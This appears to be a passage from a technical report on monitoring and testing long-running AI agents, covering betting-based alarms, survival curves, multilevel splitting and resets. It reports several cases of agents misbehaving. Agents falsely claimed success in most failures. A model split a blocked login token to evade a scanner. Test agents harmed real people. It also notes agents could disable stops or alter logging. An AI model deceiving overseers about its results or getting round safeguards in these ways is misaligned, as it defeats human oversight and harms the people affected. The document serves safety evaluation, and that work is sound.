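A small rise in the near-miss rate can be more dangerous than a large one because the agent runs much longer before the alarm. When the rate rises by half, the company needs about 63 near misses to notice. With one irreversible loss per 50 near misses, ruin will probably come first.

A formula shows what determines the outcome. Let r be the factor by which the near-miss rate exceeds the claim, so r = p/p₀, and let A be the wealth that triggers the alarm. If near misses are rare, log wealth grows by approximately p₀(r ln r − r + 1) per step, and near misses occur at a rate of p₀r per step. Dividing gives

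near misses before the alarm ≈ ln A × r / (r ln r − r + 1).

For r = 3 and A = 100 this is 10.7, close to the 10.5 in the table. If there are K near misses for every irreversible loss, the chance of ruin in that time is about 1 − e^(−N/K), where N is the number of near misses.

The claimed rate p₀ no longer appears in the formula because a lower rate gives the company more time before ruin but proportionally less information per step. If near misses were ten times rarer, with their rate rising from 0.1% to 0.3%, the alarm would take about 3,550 steps, but the chance of ruin in that time would still be about 19%.

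The alarm threshold matters less than the other two quantities because the wait depends only on its logarithm. Accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm instead of 1% lowers A to 20, shortens the wait to about 230 steps and reduces the chance of ruin from 19% to 13%. To reduce the chance of ruin to 1%, the company would need about 1,050 near misses per irreversible loss.

The company could try to detect the increased danger sooner by counting milder events, such as attempts to delete data that a permission check blocks. Suppose these normally occur on 10% of steps. If they triple along with the danger, the gambler needs only about 30 steps to raise the alarm, and the chance of ruin falls to 1.8%. But if they rise only to 15% while the danger still triples, the alarm takes about 375 steps and the company gains nothing.

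The alarm also does not protect against the risk that the claim allows. At a near-miss rate of exactly 1%, with one in 50 near misses irreversible, the chance of ruin is 7% in 350 steps and 86% in 10,000. The gambler is not expected to make money in either case. *G-CARB* (2026) proves a related result for harm within an episode. The rate of harm per step can stay below a limit in every episode while the share of episodes with harm exceeds that limit, because one harmful action is averaged over many harmless steps.

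### Many copies

A developer with 1,000 copies of the agent can bet on their steps as one stream, in the order the results arrive. The fleet completes 350 steps while the average copy completes less than one. If a faulty update raises every copy's near-miss rate to 3%, there is still a 19% chance that some customer suffers an irreversible loss during those 350 steps, but the risk for any particular customer is about 0.02%.

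Pooling doesn't help if the cause is in one copy's notes. If one copy's failure rate rises from 1% to 3% in a fleet of 1,000, the fleet's rate rises only from 1% to 1.002%. To detect the change, the developer has to test each copy separately. With an alarm threshold of 100, the developer could expect up to ten false alarms across the 1,000 tests. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in the fleet to 1% requires a threshold of 100,000 for each copy. That lengthens the wait to about 875 steps and raises the affected customer's chance of ruin in that time to 41%.

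### When the rate rises in the middle of a run

An agent may behave well for months before its failure rate rises. During that time, a gambler who bets that the rate is 3% when it is really 1% loses almost 1% of the remaining wealth per step. A typical gambler who starts with $1 has a hundredth of a cent after 1,000 steps. If the failure rate then triples, the gambler's wealth has to grow a millionfold to reach the $100 threshold. That takes about 1,050 steps instead of the 350 it would take from $1, and the agent has a 47% chance of ruin in that time.

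Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) avoid this delay in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*. A new gambler starts with $1 at every step, and the company adds up all the gamblers' wealth, so whenever the change comes, some gambler has just started. This total is an example of an e-detector, and its guarantee is weaker than the one for a single gambler's wealth. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches 1/α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α steps, so a threshold of 100 could mean a false alarm every 100 steps on average. A threshold of 10,000 raises that minimum average to 10,000 steps. If the failure rate rose to 3%, the gambler who started at the change would reach 10,000 alone in about 700 steps, and the total would reach it no later.

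Zhou and colleagues tested their monitors on notes from an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco. The scribe drafts doctors' records of patient visits. They assembled streams of drafts and the doctors' edits from the 60 days before and after a known model update. Monitors that learned what to bet on as the data arrived detected the update faster than monitors with a fixed target. Thirty notes from before a change were enough to set them up.

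The update seems to have improved the scribe. Doctors less often had to restructure the drafts or remove irrelevant material, and many rheumatologists said the notes had become better organized. An alarm for any change would have been statistically correct, but it would not have been a reason to stop the scribe. For the operations agent, the gambler should bet on an increase in near misses, or in another measure whose increase indicates a problem.

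### Tests on AI agents

Most experiments with agents have instead tested the claim that the current attempt at a task will succeed. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) starts with a verifier, a separate model that scores each of the agent's steps. The gambler's wealth is the probability of the scores so far in a failed attempt divided by their probability in a successful one. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, the method caught 78% of failed attempts and wrongly flagged 31% of successful ones, under a false-alarm limit of 40%. Applying a cut-off directly to the verifier's scores caught 84% but wrongly flagged 60%.

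Sadhuka and colleagues have to estimate those probabilities from earlier attempts, and Ville's inequality no longer guarantees the false-alarm rate if the estimates are wrong. So they record the highest wealth reached in each of several successful attempts and set the alarm threshold above nearly all of these values. A few hundred attempts were enough in their experiments.

This would be much harder for a long run. To limit false alarms to 1% with 95% confidence, the method needs at least 299 successful examples. If each example has to be a complete year-long run, that is almost the same as the 298 failure-free agent-years the developer would need to show directly that the yearly risk is below 1%. The bet against a fixed near-miss rate needs no examples to set its threshold, because p₀ comes from the developer's claim.

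Betting isn't always the best way to monitor short tasks. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues compared two versions of E-valuator with a simple cut-off on the verifier's score, calibrated on earlier examples. The cut-off was competitive and flagged wrong answers to mathematics problems earlier, about halfway through. The E-valuator version based on Ville's inequality exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% for one of the two models. Sadhuka and colleagues had found their method faster than a calibrated cut-off. Part of the disagreement may come from how delay is measured. Schirmer and colleagues average it only over the failures that a monitor catches, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late will look slower.

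The quality of the signal mattered more than the statistical method. With false alarms limited to about 30%, Schirmer and colleagues' monitors caught over 90% of one model's wrong answers using a specialized verifier, but only about half using the model's own confidence.

In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) learn the signal from past attempts. Their monitor combines yes-or-no checks, such as whether the agent has repeated an earlier action and whether the tool then failed. The gambler bets that such events occur more often than in successful attempts. In tests with a small model repairing software, stopping at the alarm saved 34% of the text that the model would have read and written, but it also stopped 14% of the attempts that would have succeeded. The share of finished repairs that were correct rose from 18.3% to 21.6%. A company would probably accept that many false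 alarms to save computing costs on a model that usually fails, but not on an agent that runs its servers.

### What the alarm can miss

A limit on false alarms doesn't ensure that a monitor catches failures, since a monitor that never raises an alarm also meets the limit. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) presents an alarm for agents that operate a desktop computer. The alarm adds up signs of difficulty, such as repeated actions and remarks like "going in circles", and is calibrated on successful attempts. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, it wrongly flagged 6.6% of successful attempts and caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end. Having a stronger model replan the task after an alarm raised the number of fully solved tasks from 290 to 305 out of 361.

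The alarm was weak at detecting failures that were fast and quiet. The agent's own reports didn't help, because it claimed success in 64 of its 71 failures. For example, an operations agent might delete the only copy of a database with a single command and show no sign of doubt. If the first visible mistake is the irreversible one, the test has no earlier near misses to use as evidence.

Even when the test counts near misses, it needs at least five to raise the alarm in the example with a true rate of 3%, because four in a row raise the gambler's wealth only to $81. If one near miss in 50 is irreversible, there is an 8% chance that at least one of the first four is irreversible.

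The company's detector may also overlook near misses. Suppose it records only half of them, but the company still tests the recorded rate against 1%. A true rate of 3% is then recorded as 1.5%, the alarm takes about 4,200 steps, and the chance of ruin in that time is 92%. If the detector records only a third, the recorded rate is exactly 1% and the gambler has no advantage. The company can reduce this problem by lowering p₀ to match what the detector records, but only if the detector keeps recording the same share of near misses. An agent that changes a logging setting could lower that share in the same week it becomes more dangerous.

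Some rises are too brief for the test to catch. If the near-miss rate triples for 100 steps and then returns to normal, a typical gambler's wealth grows less than fourfold, while the chance of ruin in those 100 steps is 6%. Other rises may be too small to matter, but the test will eventually detect them. At a true rate of 1.1%, the alarm takes about 94,000 steps. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) similarly notes that testing a single learned model of a system is uninformative because the model is almost certainly wrong in some detail. A company that wants alarms only for rises that matter should set p₀ at the lowest rate that would make it stop the agent.

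Finally, somebody or something has to respond to the alarm. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which proposes a betting alarm for agents that use tools, lists stopping the agent and handing over to a human among the possible responses. Suppose the operations agent makes ten changes an hour, and the alarm goes off on a Friday evening but nobody reads it for 60 hours. The agent completes another 600 steps in that time. At a near-miss rate of 3%, with one in 50 irreversible, the chance of ruin over the weekend is 30%, compared with 19% during the 350 steps it took to detect the problem. An automatic stop would avoid most of this risk, and a monitor that gives only a few steps' warning, such as Dhodapkar and Pishori's, would be of little use without one. But the company has to make sure that the agent can't switch off the stop, and that interrupting a job, such as a database migration, doesn't cause the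 loss that the alarm was meant to prevent.

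## What evidence would support a safety claim about an agent that runs for months?

An alarm limits the damage after deployment begins, but a company deciding whether to leave the operations agent on for three months needs evidence beforehand. It can test the agent in conditions that resemble a long run, or change the deployment to be more like the tests it has already done.

### Full-length runs, including those that stop early

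The most direct evidence comes from running many copies of the agent for the whole period. As with year-long runs, ruling out a risk above 1% requires about 298 copies that all finish without an irreversible loss. The copies, servers and tasks still have to resemble the real ones. The test also takes three months and has to be repeated for each new version of the agent.

Some runs will stop early for ordinary reasons. Suppose 100 copies start a 90-day test and two cause a serious loss in the first 30 days. On day 30, another 40 stop because their customers cancel. Of the remaining 58, three cause a loss by day 90. Counting five failures in 100 runs gives 5%, which treats the 40 stopped runs as if they had finished safely. Leaving those runs out gives 5 in 60, or 8.3%, which ignores their 30 safe days. A Kaplan–Meier survival curve counts each run for as long as it lasted:

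chance of a loss by day 90 = 1 − (98/100) × (55/58) = 7.1%.

The method assumes that the stopped runs were no riskier than the others. If operators stopped those 40 agents because they were behaving strangely, and half were about to cause a loss, the true risk was at least 25%. Testers should therefore record why each run stopped. They should also report how many runs reached each age. If only ten reach the final month and none fails, the upper limit on the risk for that month is still 26%.

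Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied survival curves to a toy task. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and stop, or wait for a larger one at the end. Agents took the small reward in 17.6% of 84,540 runs with eight models, about a third of those times at the first step. Some models had a nearly constant hazard and some mostly failed early, while two were also vulnerable late. One average rate per step would have hidden these differences. The same analysis would work for safety failures, although taking a reward early isn't one.

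Reporting results by the age of the run can reveal a decline that isn't apparent from the agent's replies. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested ten memory systems over 50 to 200 simulated sessions, asking questions at set points. One system kept the entire conversation history and searched it for relevant passages. Between sessions 8 and 50, its accuracy on stored facts that had never changed fell by 37 percentage points, because similar facts crowded out the right ones. The agent rarely declined to answer, but the prompt discouraged it from doing so.

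The test runs should also include model updates if the real agent will receive them. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the underlying model at session 30, one system that repeatedly rewrote its notes lost an additional 64% of its stored facts, while systems that searched stored records lost almost none. These experiments measured memory, not harm, but an agent could cause harm if it forgot, for example, where the only backup was stored.

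Realistic long tests can also cause the harm they are meant to measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during a cybersecurity test. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered their design. A simulated internet avoids this danger but is less realistic.

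### Starting tests in the middle of a run

Testers can also keep episodes short and start them from states that agents reach after weeks of work. In the three-state model of contamination with no recovery, a five-step episode from a clean start has a 1.4% chance of failure. When the episode starts from the state of an agent that has survived 50 steps, the chance is 12%, because about half of those agents are already contaminated. If testers ran such episodes from the states of surviving agents at steps 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 95, and multiplied the survival rates, they would get an 11% chance of surviving all 100 steps, which matches the correct 89% risk of failure.

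Evidence from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, suggests that the starting state matters. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated gripper to move a mug to a target, then tested it from starting positions all over the table instead of the usual ones. Performance fell by 37.4% when the gripper had been trained with frequent resets, and by 2% and 14.3% under two methods that used only rare resets.

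For the operations agent, a saved state should include its notes, permissions, unfinished jobs and a copy of the servers. Producing these states requires running agents for months, though a company with existing deployments may already have them. States from an older version of the agent may differ from those the new version would reach. A thousand episodes from 20 saved states cover only 20 histories, so standard errors should be clustered by saved state, just as they are clustered by task when tasks are repeated.

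Saved states also help testers find the cause of a failure. Zhu and colleagues asked the same questions three times: with the agent's own memory search, with the right stored notes supplied, and with the relevant parts of the original conversation supplied. The differences in accuracy show whether the agent failed to find a fact, save it or use it. Testers could use the same method to learn why an agent failed to follow a safety instruction from week one.

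### Tests built from incidents

An incident in deployment gives testers a starting state they know is dangerous, but they need to replay it more than once. OpenAI notes that its replays don't always reproduce the original misbehaviour, because the model's actions are partly random and the rebuilt environment is imperfect. If an agent misbehaves in 20% of replays, there is an 11% chance that it won't misbehave in any of ten replays.

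Incident tests measure the chance of failure in a dangerous situation, so they can't give a rate for a whole run unless the company also knows how often the situation occurs. If a repaired agent behaves well in all of 100 replays, the upper limit on its failure rate in that situation is about 3%. If the situation arises once every 1,000 hours, the agent could still have a 23% chance of failing in it at least once in a year. The tests also leave out any kind of failure the company hasn't noticed.

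The replay should also include the software around the model. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Rerunning the model alone would not reproduce this fault.

### Multilevel splitting

When failures are extremely rare, even tests that start in the middle of a run may produce none. Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into several less rare steps. Suppose the operations agent has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying irreplaceable data in a simulated week. Testers might choose three levels of danger: the agent obtains permission to delete production data, prepares to delete data still in use, and deletes the only copy.

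They simulate 10,000 weeks, and in about 100 of them the agent reaches the first level. Each time, they save the complete state at that moment. They then restart 10,000 copies from these 100 states and let them finish the week. About 100 reach the second level, and the testers save and restart again. If about 100 of the last 10,000 copies destroy the data, the estimate is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001.

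This takes at most 30,000 simulated weeks. If the copies were independent, the standard error would be about 17% of the estimate, and direct testing would need about 34 million weeks to be as precise. The real error is larger because many copies share a history. The copies also need some randomness after the restart, or they will all do the same thing.

The levels have to be ones the agent reaches before it fails. If an agent can destroy the database with a single mistaken command, without first reaching a warning level, the restarted copies will almost never fail that way, and the estimate will usually be too low.

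Researchers have begun to use related methods on language models. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to the internal activations of models with one, two or four layers. They estimated the chance that a model would produce a particular word or word fragment, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Their method often did best when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. A rival method that tended to overestimate did better when they penalized underestimates much more heavily, which seems more appropriate for a safety claim.

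*SCARCE* (2026) learns its levels from data and estimates the chance of a policy violation per conversation turn when some users are hostile. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses importance sampling. It cites the danger of rare failures when agents work for long periods without oversight. Both methods estimate the risk of single outputs or turns, which is a much smaller problem than simulating months of work.

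Splitting fails when testers can't save and restore the outside world. Restarting 100 copies of the operations agent from a saved state could send a customer 100 real emails. Wang and colleagues point out that a restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made. Ordinary software can prevent this by giving each request an identifying key, but a language model writes the request again and may word it differently, so the keys may not match. Splitting therefore requires a simulation that includes the customers and outside services, and the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of that simulation.

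Every design so far provides weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Monitoring the agent's reasoning could help detect this, but the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in its tests of models before release, several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

### Changing the deployment so that short tests apply

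Instead of testing for months, a company can restrict what the agent carries over or what it can destroy.

| Change | Main cost | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled resets | Lost knowledge and interrupted jobs | Changes to servers, permissions held in other systems, messages already sent |
| Memory expiry | Lost facts, possibly including instructions | Everything outside the notes, and newer notes based on old errors |
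| Limits on irreversible actions | Delays, storage and staff time | Recoverable mistakes, and any way around the limit |
| Caps on exposure | Less work per agent | The chance of a failure, though not its size |
| Staged extension of run length | Months of waiting | Faults that appear only after the longest completed stage |

Engineers call scheduled restarts, such as the ordered shutdown of the Boeing 787's power every 120 days, software rejuvenation. *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025) ran four programs written by language models under long workloads and found that all four deteriorated. In *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026), growing memory use was the most consistent sign of deterioration, and some programs written by people deteriorated just as badly. A restart frees that memory, but an agent that saved a false note will read it again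 after restarting.

A reset therefore has to produce a regeneration, meaning that nothing harmful remains from the previous cycle. In the three-state model without recovery, a complete reset every five steps reduces the risk over 100 steps from 89% to 24%, the figure predicted from five-step tests. If each reset removes existing contamination only half the time, the risk is 49%. Resets could fail this way if they clear only the agent's notes and half of the errors are in server settings, or if a second agent has copied a false note and later passes it back.

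Letting old notes expire is less disruptive, but choosing what to forget isn't easy. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with one recent model, a system that kept the whole history gave an outdated value for 54% of the facts that had changed. A system that kept condensing its notes gave outdated values for only 4%, but it lost 97% of the facts it was supposed to remember. A company should at least keep safety instructions outside the memory that expires.

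Limits on irreversible actions directly address the worst losses. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes important data twice a year on average. If deletion is permanent, the chance of at least one permanent loss in a year is 86%. If deleted data stays recoverable for 30 days and staff notice 95% of the errors in that time, the chance falls to 9.5%. The remaining risk depends on how well staff notice errors, which the company can measure by planting test errors.

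The agent must not be able to get around the limit. OpenAI describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked its login token, the model disguised the token by splitting it into two fragments, which its program rejoined when it ran. A limit that prevents mistakes may not stop an agent this persistent, so the agent's permissions should make the forbidden action impossible where possible.

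A company could cap its exposure by letting each agent manage only five servers, or spend at most $1,000 a month. It can then calculate the largest possible loss without knowing the failure rate, as long as no common fault affects many agents at once.

With staged extension, the company allows runs of one day, then two, then four, and extends the limit only if the previous stage goes well. Within each stage, it can use a betting alarm to watch for an increase in near misses. If 50 copies complete a stage safely, the upper limit on the risk in that stage is about 6%, but their success gives no direct evidence about the next stage. For example, a 787 would have passed the 128-day stage and lost power before the end of the 256-day stage.

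### Robots that learn without resets

Reinforcement-learning researchers have studied learning without resets for years, because otherwise somebody has to put a robot and its objects back after every attempt. *Leave no Trace* (2017) proposed training a second policy (a rule for choosing actions) to return the robot to its starting state. By 2021 several such methods existed, and Sharma and colleagues compared them on six simulated tasks. The methods failed most clearly at inserting a peg in a hole. The best of them succeeded 2% of the time, while a robot trained with frequent resets learned to do it every time.

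Each method received one score for its final performance from a clean start and another for its average reward over the whole training run. The two scores could give opposite rankings. On the mug task, plain reinforcement learning scored lowest from a clean start (0.32, compared with at least 0.94 for the specialized methods) but had the highest average reward over the run. This was probably because it tended to stay at the goal and keep collecting rewards, while the other methods kept moving away to practise. A company that looked only at the clean-start score could choose the wrong agent for a long run.

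Even these experiments reset the robot every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that experiments with such resets don't show how learning would proceed without them. *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (2023) shows that resets may be unavoidable. If the only guarantee is that the agent could avoid resets from its first starting state, then for any learning method there is a problem in which the number of resets grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

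Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, varied how easily a mistake becomes permanent. A simulated robot arm moved objects on a table and could not reach any that fell off. Without resets, moving the targets closer to the edge raised the share of runs that ended with the robot permanently stuck from 10% to 95%. The share stayed at zero when resets were available. The researchers then added a shelf within the arm's reach, just below the edge. Objects fell off the table as often as before, but no run ended with the robot stuck.

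Like recoverable deletion for the operations agent, the shelf prevents permanent loss without making the robot any more careful. The result for resets transfers less well, because a simulator's reset also puts the object back on the table. Shaik and Venkataraman also tested a safety system that intervenes before a permanent failure. It accurately predicted which states were recoverable, but it mainly helped when the robot could still avoid the trap.

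### What developers and regulators ask for now

Current reporting rarely accounts for the length of a run. Rabanser and colleagues proposed twelve reliability metrics in February 2026, all of which are averages over tasks or repeated attempts rather than rates per hour. They do recommend repeating tests over time, because an agent's reliability can decline unnoticed as its surroundings change. They also recommend setting stricter requirements for agents that act without human review.

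The system cards that developers publish with new models mostly report the share of prompts, tasks or test scenarios in which something went wrong. Risk reports are broader but tend to state their conclusions in words. In its pilot report on sabotage risk, from October 2025, Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models estimate the probability and severity of systemic risks, monitor their models after release and report serious incidents. They can give these estimates in words or numbers, and the code doesn't require a rate per unit of running time. Driverless-car companies, by contrast, already report crashes per million miles.

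A rate per hour would be better than a rate per episode, but it would also need to be broken down by how long the agent had been running. Suppose one developer has run 10,000 agents for a day each, and another has run 28 agents for a year each. Both have observed about 10,000 agent-days, and neither has seen an irreversible loss. The second developer can say with 95% confidence that an agent's risk of causing such a loss within a year is at most about 10%. The first can claim the same limit only by assuming that an agent is no more dangerous later in the year than on its first day.
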